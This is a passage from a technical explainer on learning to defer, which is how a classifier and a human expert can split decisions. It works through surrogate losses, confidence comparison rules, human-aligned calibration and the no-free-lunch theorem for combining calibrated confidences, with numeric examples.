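Nobody knows p(x) or h(x) exactly, so the system must learn from past cases when to defer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). Their system has a classifier and a rejector that decides whether the classifier or the person answers each case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, argue that the loss function in the earlier work is not consistent, and they propose one that is. A loss function is the quantity training tries to reduce, and it is consistent if minimizing it yields the optimal rule, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

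A designer wants to minimize the system's error rate, which counts the classifier's errors on accepted cases and the person's errors on deferred ones. But training consists of many small adjustments, and a small adjustment usually changes no decision, so the error rate can't be used to tell which adjustments would help. Designers therefore minimize a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

Mozannar and Sontag build theirs by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. With K ordinary answers, the model chooses among K + 1 actions. The right answer costs 0 and a wrong answer costs 1. Deferring costs 0 if the person was right on that case and 1 if she was wrong. The model gives each action k a score g(k), and the softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

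s(k) = e^g(k) / Σⱼ e^g(j)

If c(k) is the cost of action k and C is the highest cost of any action in that case, the general loss is

−Σₖ (C − c(k)) log s(k)

Each action's weight is the amount it saves compared with the worst action. When all costs are 0 or 1, wrong answers have a weight of 0 and drop out, which leaves

loss = −log s(right answer) − [person right] × log s(defer)

where the bracket is 1 if the person was right and 0 if she was wrong.

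The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier. It is large when the right answer has a small share, so reducing it raises that share. The second term applies only to cases that the person got right, and reducing it raises the share of "defer". The shares must add up to 1, so in those cases raising one leaves less for the other. In cases that the person got wrong, only the first term applies, and the model just learns to answer.

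Averaged over all cases with the same x, the weight on each answer is its probability, and the weight on "defer" is h(x). A sum of this form is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights. The weights add to 1 + h(x), so the most likely answer gets a share of p(x) / (1 + h(x)) and "defer" gets h(x) / (1 + h(x)). "Defer" therefore has the largest share exactly when h(x) > p(x), which is the optimal rule.

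For the worked example, suppose the questions are yes-or-no and x tells the system only which band a case is in.

| Model confidence | Person's accuracy | Share of likelier answer | Share of other answer | Share of "defer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.514 | 0.027 | 0.459 |
| 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.455 | 0.114 | 0.432 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.353 | 0.235 | 0.412 |

The system defers only the last band and gets 875 cases right.

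An existing classifier needs one extra output to use this loss. Mozannar and Sontag also suggest multiplying the first term by a number α in the cases where the person was right. With an α below 1, training puts less weight on the cases the person gets right and more on those the person gets wrong. In general, though, any α other than 1 removes the guarantee of reaching the optimal rule, so a designer has to choose α by testing.

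This loss works poorly when each review carries a penalty. If the review penalty is c and the person is wrong, the total penalty for deferring is 1 + c, which makes it the worst action. A wrong answer from the model has a penalty of 1, which is c lower, so every wrong answer gets a weight of c. With 1,000 possible answers and c = 0.05, the right answer has a weight of 1.05, while the 999 wrong answers have a combined weight of about 50. The model learns to spread its shares almost evenly and classifies poorly, a problem called underfitting. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) credits Narasimhan and colleagues with tracing the problem to this extra weight on wrong answers. One remedy is to account for the review penalty only after training.

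### Estimating how often the person is right

Designers often want an estimate of h(x) as well as a decision on whether to defer, because they can then change the penalty for a review without retraining, or rank cases by h(x) − p(x) when reviewers have limited time.

In theory, the softmax loss provides an estimate of h, the probability that the person is right. "Defer" should get a share of h / (1 + h) of the softmax probability, so a share s implies h = s / (1 − s), and a share of 0.412 gives h = 0.70. But a trained model can give "defer" a share of 0.60, which would mean that the person is right 150% of the time. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) describes this estimate as unbounded and contrasts it with the bounded estimate from one-vs-all training.

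In the one-vs-all method, which Verma and Nalisnick developed in 2022, the model makes K + 1 separate yes-or-no predictions. For each of the K possible answers, it estimates the probability that the answer is right, and for "defer" it estimates the probability that the person is right. Each estimate comes from its own logistic curve, so it lies between 0 and 1, and the estimates don't have to sum to 1. The system then compares them directly. Cao and colleagues later showed that a softmax can also give valid probabilities if it treats "defer" differently from the ordinary answers.

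A bounded estimate can still be wrong, so the designer should check its calibration on cases that the system did not train on.

### Fitting a rejector to a finished model

A simpler approach is to train the classifier alone, then train a rejector to compare that classifier with the person. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) call this staged learning, as opposed to joint learning, which trains both together.

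Staged learning can waste a small model's capacity. Mozannar and Sontag describe data with two groups, in which the person classifies the larger group perfectly and a linear classifier could separate the classes in the smaller one. If the linear classifier is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and probably separates the classes in neither. Joint learning lets it fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the person.

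Charusaie and colleagues prove how much this can matter for yes-or-no questions. They measure a model's flexibility by its VC dimension, the largest number of points it can label in every possible way, which is d for the classifier and r for the rejector. With the most favourable models with these dimensions, but the least favourable data and person, staged learning adds between 1 / (d + 1) and r / d to the error rate. If r is 2, that is between 9 and 20 percentage points when d is 10, and between 0.1 and 0.2 points when d is 1,000. A very flexible classifier therefore has little to gain from learning about the person during its own training, though the system may still need to defer to her.

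This favours staged learning for large models, which few organizations could retrain for each reviewer anyway. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) treats the finished model as one more expert, leaving only the choice among experts to learn. CoDoC, a system for cancer screening covered in a later section, also works with a finished model.

Joint learning needs the input, the right answer and the person's answer for every training case. Staged learning can train the classifier on a large set of inputs and right answers, and needs the person's answers only for a smaller set used to train the rejector. Neither approach requires the person to state their confidence.

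Both approaches need correct answers from a source other than the person, such as a laboratory test. If the system treated her own answers as correct, she would appear perfect and it would defer every case to her. Both also assume that she does as well on deferred cases as on the recorded ones, although people may behave differently once a system decides which cases they see.

### When the person has few decisions on record

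A hospital may have a million labeled scans but a new radiologist's opinion on only a hundred of them. Charusaie and colleagues propose active learning, in which an algorithm picks the cases she reviews so that it needs as few of her answers as possible to learn where she makes mistakes.

Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, use other people's answers to model how people err. One network summarizes a person's few recorded answers, and a second uses the summary to predict whether she will be right on a new image. When the second network is at least 95% confident about an image she has no recorded answer for, it is trained to make the same prediction for a distorted copy of that image. The method then simulates her answer to every training image, using the right label if the network predicts she will be right and a random wrong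 label otherwise. The deferral system is trained on these simulated answers.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best version of the method reached 89.1% accuracy with 100 recorded answers per person. The classifier alone reached 76.3%, and the people alone reached 82.0%. On traffic signs, 86 answers per person were enough to raise accuracy from 74.8% to 92.9%.

The people were simulated, however, and their mistakes were unusually easy to learn. On CIFAR-10, each was always right on eight of the ten classes and always wrong on the other two. The method depends on this kind of consistency, and Ramgolam and colleagues warn that a few erratic answers in the small starting set could do disproportionate harm. They also deliberately used a weak classifier, since a strong one would have left little reason to defer.

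When the simulated people knew only two of the ten classes, the two versions of the main method scored 0.9 and 3.6 points below the classifier alone. A trained system can do worse than its classifier, for example by deferring too often, although the optimal rule never would because it can always accept every answer. A designer should therefore check that deferring helps before switching it on.

### Choosing among several people

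With several people available, the optimal rule is to defer to the person most likely to be right on the case if her chance of being right exceeds p(x). The softmax loss extends to several people by including a "defer" action for each person and a term that rewards that action whenever the person was right. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) derives a general family of such losses that includes this one.

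Adding a person can make the trained system worse, even though it can never make the optimal rule worse. Liu and colleagues started with an image classifier and added simulated "dog experts" one at a time. Each was 85% accurate on five kinds of dog, 75% accurate on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. As they added more experts, the classifier became less accurate, and eventually so did the whole system.

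The reason is that adding people narrows the gap between the two answers' shares. In the 0.60 band of the worked example, the shares are 0.353 and 0.235 with one person, a gap of 0.118. With ten people who are each right 70% of the time, the weights add up to 1 + 7 = 8, so the shares are 0.075 and 0.050, a gap of only 0.025. The better answer still has the larger share, but the smaller gap makes it harder for a model to learn which answer that is from limited data.

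Liu and colleagues propose a loss with at most one deferral term per training case. That term rewards deferring to the person with the highest deferral score among those who got the case right. Training needs a loss without jumps, and picking the highest-scoring person, right or wrong, would make the loss jump whenever the top score passed from someone who was right to someone who was wrong. Liu and colleagues prove that their version is still consistent and report better results with simulated and real experts. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* instead avoids putting answers and people in a single set of competing actions.

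### People whose accuracy changes

Most of these methods treat h(x) as fixed, but people get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. When a person's accuracy changes over time, the optimal rule compares p(x) with their chance of being right at that moment.

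Mou and colleagues trained a rejector that also uses the person's recent record of right and wrong answers. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with simulated people whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. It scored 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher than a system that ignored time. When they replayed the annotators' actual answers instead, the gains were 0.8 to 3.8 points, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

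Most of the gain came from the rejector learning when in a session each annotator tended to make mistakes, so withholding all feedback about recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when an annotator departed from their usual pattern. In a separate test on chest X-rays, the average AUROC rose from 0.792 to about 0.837, but the researchers had exaggerated the simulated radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to compare, so the gain with a real radiologist could be much smaller.

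The system learns whether a person is right only on the cases it defers to her. If it stops deferring to her when she is tired, it can't detect that she has recovered. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, address this by occasionally choosing at random among all the possible answers and all the people then available. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the average extra loss compared with the best fixed strategy is at most proportional to T^(−1/3), where T is the number of cases, so halving this limit takes eight times as many cases.

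Random choices are hard to justify where errors do serious harm. In the version with this guarantee, the system still has a 10% chance of choosing at random at the thousandth case, and some of its random choices are answers that nobody checks. The random sample of accepted cases recommended in the previous section would be safer and would also show whether a tired radiologist has recovered.

### What the rejector cannot see

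Even with plenty of data and a person whose skill never changes, a rejector may be unable to identify which cases to hand to the person. Nalisnick and colleagues describe a rejector as sorting cases into groups and giving every case in a group the same estimate of the person's accuracy. They prove that if each estimate equals the person's true average accuracy in that group, the rejector makes the fewest possible errors if and only if no group mixes cases the person should answer with cases the model should answer.

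The worked example with the nurse shows why calibration alone is not enough. A rejector that estimates her accuracy at 0.76 throughout the 0.80 band is perfectly calibrated for that band, but it accepts all 250 of the model's answers and loses the 8 extra right answers she would have given on medical cases. To recover them, the rejector needs separate estimates of her accuracy on medical cases and on other cases.

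The finer the distinctions in a person's expertise, the more groups the rejector needs. In the extreme case, the rejector would have to capture so much of what she knows that she might no longer be needed. Nalisnick and colleagues make the rejector's task easier by giving it the model's output as well as the case, so it doesn't have to infer the model's confidence from the case alone. Madras and colleagues had already done this in 2018, but most later systems did not.

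Training can't help when the person relies on information that the system can't observe. Suppose 100 cases look identical to the system, and the model is right on 80% of them. A nurse is right on 98% of the 50 cases where she has met the patient and 54% of the other 50, which averages 76%. The rejector therefore does best by accepting all 100 of the model's answers, and 80 are right. If the system recorded which patients she had met, the rejector could defer those 50 cases, and the expected number of right answers would be 49 + 40 = 89.

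Nalisnick and colleagues show that this loss disappears only if the hidden information never changes whether the model or the person should answer. But hidden information is a main reason to involve a person. A rejector can still use this information if it raises the person's average accuracy, as it would if she had met most of the patients, but it cannot identify the individual cases she knows more about.

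### Letting the person choose from a shorter list

The system can also defer part of a decision by ruling out unlikely answers and letting the person choose among the rest. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) builds on earlier work by Straitouri and colleagues, who required the person to pick from the remaining answers so that people would not have to judge when to trust the model.

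Conformal prediction sets the length of the list. The designer chooses a tolerance α, the share of cases in which the list may leave out the right answer, and then builds the lists to meet that tolerance.

1. Take n cases with known answers that the model did not train on.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
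3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, list every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 cases and α = 0.10, q is the 90th lowest score. If q is 0.85, the list includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. When the model gives four answers probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the person chooses between the first two. When it gives one answer a probability of 0.92, the list contains only that answer, which amounts to accepting the model's recommendation. A list of every possible answer leaves the decision entirely to the person.

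The list includes the right answer with probability at least 1 − α, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. This guarantee holds on average over cases, so the list may omit the right answer more often for some types of case than for others. The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the ones used to set q, so it can fail on unfamiliar inputs, as a confidence threshold can.

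Raising α shortens the lists, which rules out more wrong answers but also leaves out the right one more often, forcing the person to be wrong. If the lists contain the right answer 95% of the time, a person who was right on 80.5% of cases without them must be right on at least 84.7% of the cases where the list contains the right answer (0.805 / 0.95 = 0.847), or the lists will make her less accurate overall.

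How much a list helps also depends on which wrong answers it removes. Paat and Shen assume that when some options are removed, people choose among the rest in the same proportions as before. Suppose someone shown a cat answers "cat" 70% of the time, "dog" 20% and "deer" 10%. Removing "deer" raises their accuracy to 0.70 / 0.90 = 78%, while removing "dog" raises it to 0.70 / 0.80 = 88%. A conformal list depends only on the model's probabilities, so it doesn't account for this difference. Paat and Shen cite work by De Toni and colleagues on building lists that make the person as accurate as possible.

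Paat and Shen's method chooses which people to rely on in each case. It drops anyone whose first answer is not on the list, or whose past errors suggest less than an even chance of being right, and usually takes a majority vote among the rest. In simulations based on real people's answers to two sets of images, it did better than choosing people at random. But those people had answered without seeing a list, so the simulations show how people would choose from a list only if the assumption about proportions holds. The method needs everyone's first answer before it can choose whom to rely on, so it may improve accuracy but doesn't reduce the reviewers' work.

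## Weighing the model's confidence against the person's own

A nurse will probably be surer about patients she has met. Even if the system has no record of which patients those are, she can report how sure she is, and a rule that compares her confidence with the model's can use that information.

### The switch point

Suppose first that the person is right with the same probability h on every case. Li and Steyvers derive the model confidence at which she should switch from her own answer to the model's. They convert the model's confidence c to log-odds, logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)). They assume the log-odds follow two bell curves with the same spread σ, one for right answers centred on μ₁ and one for wrong answers centred on a lower value, μ₀. The model's overall accuracy is θ.

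1. Before anyone looks at c, the log-odds that the model is right are logit(θ).
2. By Bayes' rule, seeing c adds [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ²] × [logit(c) − (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2]. This is positive when logit(c) is closer to μ₁ than to μ₀.
3. The model is exactly as likely to be right as the person when the total equals logit(h).
4. Solving for c gives the switch point c*, where logit(c*) = σ²[logit(h) − logit(θ)] / (μ₁ − μ₀) + (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2.

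The person should accept the model's recommendation when c is at least c*. For example, suppose the model is right 70% of the time and the person 80%, with μ₁ = 1, μ₀ = −1 and σ = 1. Then c* is 0.57, well below 0.80, because this model is underconfident and its answers at 0.57 confidence are right 80% of the time. If the model's confidence were calibrated, c* would equal h, the person's accuracy, which is also the threshold that Chow's rule gives when reviews are free.

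### When a less accurate model is the better partner

In this setup, discrimination (or metacognitive sensitivity) depends only on the distance between the two curves, d = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ, and the AUROC is Φ(d / √2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The accuracy of the person and the model together is

h[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)], where r = [logit(h) − logit(θ)] / d − d / 2

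The first square bracket is the share of cases she decides herself, which includes both the right and wrong model answers that fall below the switch point. She gets a fraction h of these cases right. The last term is the share of cases in which she accepts a right answer from the model. In the example above, she accepts 57% of the recommendations and the joint accuracy is 88%.

The formula shows that a less accurate model can produce better joint decisions than a more accurate one. Suppose a person who is right 80% of the time can work with either of two models. One is 84% accurate with an AUROC of 0.65, and the other is 80% accurate with an AUROC of 0.85. Joint accuracy is 85.6% with the first model and 88.6% with the second. Li and Steyvers call this an inversion scenario. It cannot happen when the person is only guessing, because she should then accept every recommendation, which makes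 the joint accuracy equal to the model's.

In a test of the idea, 110 people watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was most common. Each person gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the answer and confidence of one of five simulated AI assistants, and could then revise their response. The correct answer appeared after each of the 100 trials. The last column of the table shows the formula's predictions when h is each group's accuracy before advice.

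| AI accuracy | AI AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People did better with the 55% assistant than with any of the three 66% assistants that had a lower AUROC, and Li and Steyvers found all three differences statistically significant. However, each group had only 21 to 23 people, and an AUROC of 0.99 is far above what language models achieve, since the best signals described earlier reached about 0.84.

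The formula also assumes that the person is equally accurate at every level of model confidence. In the worked example, if the person were right on 80.5% of cases in every band, deferring both lower bands would give 892 right answers in total. The person is actually less accurate on cases where the model's confidence is low, so the best threshold gives only 875.

### The comparison rule

Because people's confidence usually varies from case to case, a designer can find a separate switch point for each level of the person's confidence. If the model's and the person's confidence are both calibrated, the rule is to accept the model's recommendation when its confidence exceeds the person's and defer to the person otherwise. The person's confidence often needs recalibrating first. If she is right on 84% of the cases where she rates her confidence as "high", the rule should use 0.84 for those cases.

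This rule depends on the person's discrimination as well as the model's. In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers paired 20 variants of image classifiers with the recorded answers of people who had sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. For each pair, they converted both confidences into observed accuracies and took the answer with the higher accuracy.

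Pairs did better when either party discriminated better, and some less accurate people with better discrimination formed stronger pairs than more accurate people did. But the effect of the model's discrimination was only about half what the theory predicted (a regression coefficient of 0.07 instead of 0.15). The researchers used the same 200 images to calibrate each pair and to measure accuracy, which probably made the rule look somewhat better than it would on new images. Nobody in the study saw any advice, so it tests the rule but not how people would apply it.

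### How the comparison can go wrong

Accepting is the better choice when the model is more likely to be right than the person, given both confidences. The comparison rule estimates each one's chance of being right from that one's confidence alone. This works if a given confidence corresponds to the same chance of being right whatever the other's confidence is, but calibration doesn't guarantee that.

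In the worked example, the person gets 105 of the 150 cases in the 0.60 band right. Suppose she is 84% confident in 75 of the cases and gets 63 right, and 56% confident in the other 75 and gets 42 right, so she is perfectly calibrated. The comparison rule defers to her where she is 84% confident and accepts the model's answer in the rest, because 0.60 is higher than 0.56. The result depends on how the model's 90 right answers are split between the two groups.

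| Model right where she is 84% confident | Model right where she is 56% confident | Person decides all | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 75 | 45 of 75 | 105 | 63 + 45 = 108 |
| 54 of 75 | 36 of 75 | 105 | 63 + 36 = 99 |
| 36 of 75 | 54 of 75 | 105 | 63 + 54 = 117 |

The model is calibrated at 0.60 across the band in every row, and the rule makes the same choices each time. In the middle row, the rule gets 6 fewer answers right than deferring everything would, because the model is right on only 48% of the cases where she is unsure. This could easily happen in practice, since a blurred scan is hard for both a radiologist and a model. The rule gains most in the last row, where the model does well on the cases she finds difficult.

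### Human-aligned calibration

The model in the middle row is calibrated on average, but not at each level of the person's confidence. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that this kind of mismatch can even make every sensible way of using the two confidences suboptimal.

In a yes-or-no decision, the person's confidence and the model's can both be expressed as the probability that the answer is "yes". A decision rule is monotone if raising either confidence, or both, never changes the decision from "yes" to "no". Under such a rule, a doctor who treats a patient when she and the model are both 70% confident that treatment will help also treats when both are 80% confident. Some researchers argue that any rational person follows a monotone rule.

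Suppose a doctor and a model check the same 400 scans for tumours. Both mistake scar tissue for tumours, so many of the scans they both flag are harmless. The table shows how many scans in each group contain a tumour.

| | Doctor leans "no" | Doctor leans "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| **Model confidence 0.35** | 10 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| **Model confidence 0.60** | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, because tumours appear in 70 of the 200 scans it scores at 0.35 and 120 of the 200 it scores at 0.60. Tumours are more common when the doctor leans "yes" (50%) than when she leans "no" (45%). The best rule is to answer "yes" when either the doctor leans "yes" or the model's score is 0.60, but not both, and "no" otherwise. It gets 90 + 60 + 80 + 60 = 290 scans right. But this rule isn't monotone, because when the doctor leans "yes", a higher score from the model changes the answer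 to "no". A doctor would be unlikely to dismiss a tumour for that reason. The best monotone rule is to answer "yes" when the doctor leans "yes", the model's score is 0.60, or both, and it gets 270 right.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many decision problems like this. In each, the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated and the probability that the correct answer is "yes" never falls as the person's confidence rises, but every monotone rule does worse than the best rule. A better model doesn't necessarily solve the problem, which can occur even if the model's confidence is the true probability given everything the model can observe, because the person's confidence also depends on other information and on chance.

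A property called human-alignment prevents this. The model's confidence is perfectly aligned with the person's if, whenever both confidences are at least as high in one group of cases as in another, "yes" is at least as likely in the first group. The tumour example violates this because, at a model confidence of 0.60, the share of tumours falls from 80% to 40% as the doctor's confidence rises.

A looser version, α-alignment, allows the probability of "yes" to fall by up to α in such a comparison, after excluding at most a fraction α/2 of the cases at each level of the person's confidence. Human-aligned calibration requires α-alignment and calibration to within α on all but a fraction α of cases.

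Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then prove that, under α-alignment, some monotone rule comes close to the best possible rule. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the gap is at most 2.5α, so an α of 0.02 limits the loss to 5 percentage points. Under perfect alignment, some monotone rule is optimal.

Even when the theorem applies, a person may not find that rule, and the model may not help her. For example, a model that gives the same confidence in every case is perfectly aligned with anyone whose own confidence rises with the chance of "yes", but its confidence doesn't help her distinguish one case from another.

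### Recalibrating at each level of the person's confidence

A designer can achieve human-aligned calibration through multicalibration, which means calibrating a score within each of several groups as well as overall. Here the groups are the levels of the person's confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that calibration to within α/2 at every level guarantees α-aligned calibration.

1. Collect cases with known answers, the model's confidence, and the confidence the person stated before seeing the model's.
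2. Sort the cases by the person's level of confidence, such as low, medium or high.
3. Within each level, divide the cases into equal-sized bins by the model's confidence.
4. Replace the model's confidence in each bin with the share of those cases in which the answer was "yes".

In the tumour example, the new confidences are 0.10 and 0.80 when the doctor leans "no", and 0.60 and 0.40 when she leans "yes". Saying "yes" whenever the new confidence is above 0.50 is a monotone rule, and it gets all 290 right.

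The same idea fixes the comparison rule in the 0.60 band. The model is right on 54 of the 75 cases where she is 84% confident and 36 of the 75 where she is 56% confident, so its confidence becomes 0.72 in the first half and 0.48 in the second. Her confidence is higher in both halves, so the rule defers all 150 cases to her, and she gets 105 right.

The method has two drawbacks. The person has to state her confidence before she sees the model's, because the model confidence she is shown depends on her own. The method also needs more data, since each level of her confidence requires its own set of cases. For a fixed number of levels and bins, halving α requires about four times as many cases.

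It also changes her role. The adjusted number already takes her stated confidence into account, so with enough data she could follow it. Her final judgment then adds something only if she knows more than her stated confidence conveys.

### Does alignment improve decisions?

For the 2023 evidence, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used 15,063 answers from 471 people in an existing dataset, where people answered yes-or-no questions before and after seeing a model's confidence. In the table, the alignment error is the largest fall in the chance that the correct answer is "yes" when neither the person's confidence nor the model's falls. The other columns give the AUROC for separating "yes" cases from "no" cases, not right answers from wrong ones.

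| Task | Largest alignment error | Model alone | People alone | People with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating paintings | 0.058 | 0.867 | 0.727 | 0.820 |
| Detecting sarcasm | 0.224 | 0.899 | 0.825 | 0.865 |
| Recognizing cities | 0.013 | 0.844 | 0.790 | 0.847 |
| Guessing incomes | 0.298 | 0.800 | 0.773 | 0.799 |

People with the model did better than the model alone only on the best-aligned task, and only by 0.003. On the other three tasks, the results track alignment less closely. On income, the worst-aligned task, people with the model came within 0.001 of the model alone, but on paintings, the second-best-aligned task, they fell short by 0.047. The four tasks also differ in many other ways, so we can't conclude that alignment caused the differences in results.

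Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested this directly in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, using a card game with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. The player then saw an AI's calibrated confidence and could revise the guess. The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards to show. In the least aligned group, they tended to show too few red cards when the pile had more red than the AI's confidence implied, and too many when it had less.

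The largest alignment error was 0.20 in that group, and 0.10 and 0.06 in two better-aligned groups. When players' first guess was not the best one for the pile, those in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. When their first guess was already the best, they did 1 to 2 points worse.

However, the groups saw differently biased cards, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. A cleaner comparison kept the misleading cards and used multicalibration to change only the AI's confidence. This reduced the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. Final guesses improved by about 2 points both for players who had started with the best guess and for those who hadn't, but the evidence was strong for the former and weak for the latter. Multicalibration seems to help, but by much less than the comparison between groups suggests.

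### Learning the best rule faster

Alignment may also make the best rule easier to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a learner who makes T yes-or-no decisions and sees the right answer after each. It measures regret, the total value lost compared with using the best rule from the start.

Suppose the person's confidence has H levels and the model's has B. Without alignment, the learner may have to learn the best decision separately for each of the H × B combinations. For any learning method, there is a problem in which regret over T rounds grows at least in proportion to √(HBT).

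Under perfect alignment, the best rule has a single threshold on the model's confidence for each level of the person's confidence. With 4 levels for the person and 10 for the model, the learner has to learn 4 thresholds instead of 40 separate decisions. Each case also gives information about every threshold at that level of human confidence, because the learner can check what each one would have decided. A simple algorithm that picks the threshold with the best record so far has regret of at most order √(HT log T), which doesn't depend on B. If H is small enough compared with T, the bound improves to order √(T log T).

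The advantage grows with the number of levels in the model's confidence. Ignoring constants, √(HBT) is √(B / log T) times as large as √(HT log T). After 1,000 decisions, that ratio is about 1.2 for 10 levels and 3.8 for 100.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues replayed data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. On every task except the income task, their algorithm had lower regret than one that learned each combination separately, even though none of the data was perfectly aligned. The algorithm mainly needs the chance of "yes" to rise with the model's confidence at each level of human confidence, which was roughly true in the other tasks. These tests show that an algorithm learns faster, but people may not learn in the same way. The method also needs the right answer after every decision, and a bank never finds out whether a loan it refused would have been repaid.

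### The no-free-lunch theorem

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove, under three assumptions, that essentially no formula can safely combine two calibrated confidences without data on how they relate.

- Each question has two possible answers, and the goal is to get as many right as possible.
- Two or more parties each give a probability of "yes", and each party's probabilities are perfectly calibrated.
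- A fixed rule with no randomness turns these probabilities, and nothing else, into an answer.

They call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party in every situation that meets these assumptions. The theorem states that every reliable rule is "non-collaborative". This means that when every party's probability is strictly between 0 and 1, the rule always gives the answer to which one particular party, the same one every time, assigns the higher probability. If that party's probability is exactly 0.5, the rule must always choose the same answer.

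The comparison rule is therefore not reliable, and neither is averaging the probabilities or accepting the model's answer above a fixed threshold and the person's below it. For any rule that sometimes overrules each party, the proof constructs cases where overruling them is wrong. Applying that construction to the comparison rule can produce these 34 cases.

| Cases | Right answer | Model's probability of "yes" | Person's probability of "yes" | Comparison rule |
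|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.20 | No (wrong) |
| 2 | No | 0.60 | 0 | No |
| 12 | No | 0 | 0.20 | No |
| 3 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.60 | No (wrong) |
| 2 | No | 0 | 0.60 | No |
| 12 | No | 0.20 | 0 | No |

The model and the person are both perfectly calibrated. For instance, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 in five cases, and the answer is "yes" in three of them. The model and the person each get 29 cases right, but the comparison rule gets only 28. The answer is always "yes" when one party gives 0.60 and the other gives 0.20, but neither party's calibration shows this.

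The comparison rule can still succeed, even though the theorem shows that success can't be guaranteed. It gets 108 right in one version of the 0.60 band and 117 in another, and the theorem doesn't establish how common the bad situations are. The theorem also doesn't apply to rules that use more than the probabilities. Peng and colleagues give learning to defer as an example. Knowing that the parties' errors are independent can also make a guarantee possible, as when a majority vote of independent jurors is more accurate than any one of them. But a person and a model that learned from similar cases are unlikely to be independent.

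The result can change under other measures of success. If probabilities are scored by squared error, for example, averaging the parties' probabilities is never worse than using the worst party's. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to questions with more than two answers.

The theorem allows one exception, a rule that gives one party the final say unless the other is completely certain. Since both parties are calibrated, a probability of exactly 0 or 1 is never wrong. A probability of 0.95 isn't enough, because the party giving it could be wrong in most of the cases where the two disagree. In practice, a model that reports 100% confidence is sometimes wrong, so even this exception needs checking against real cases.

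Without a guarantee, a designer has to measure how often the model and the person are each right at each combination of their confidence levels, which takes many cases. If the model gets 45 of 75 cases right, the 95% margin of error on its 60% accuracy is about 11 percentage points, too wide to show whether the model is more accurate than a person who is right 56% of the time. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,000 cases for that combination alone.

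## Accepting on the strength of an explanation

Two recommendations with the same confidence can come with very different explanations, and the difference might help a person tell which is right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as the supporting details that come with an answer, whether or not they describe how the model reached it. Under the simplest policy, the person accepts the recommendation if the explanation looks sound to her and decides the case herself if it doesn't.

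### The explanation as a test

This policy uses the explanation as a test of the recommendation, and the test can give false positives. Let a be the probability that the explanation looks sound when the model is right, and b the same probability when the model is wrong. Let p be the model's calibrated confidence and h the person's accuracy.

1. Before she reads the explanation, the odds that the model is right are p / (1 − p).
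2. By Bayes' rule, a sound-looking explanation multiplies those odds by a / b, the likelihood ratio.
3. An unsound-looking explanation multiplies them by (1 − a) / (1 − b).
4. She should accept if the resulting odds exceed her own, h / (1 − h).

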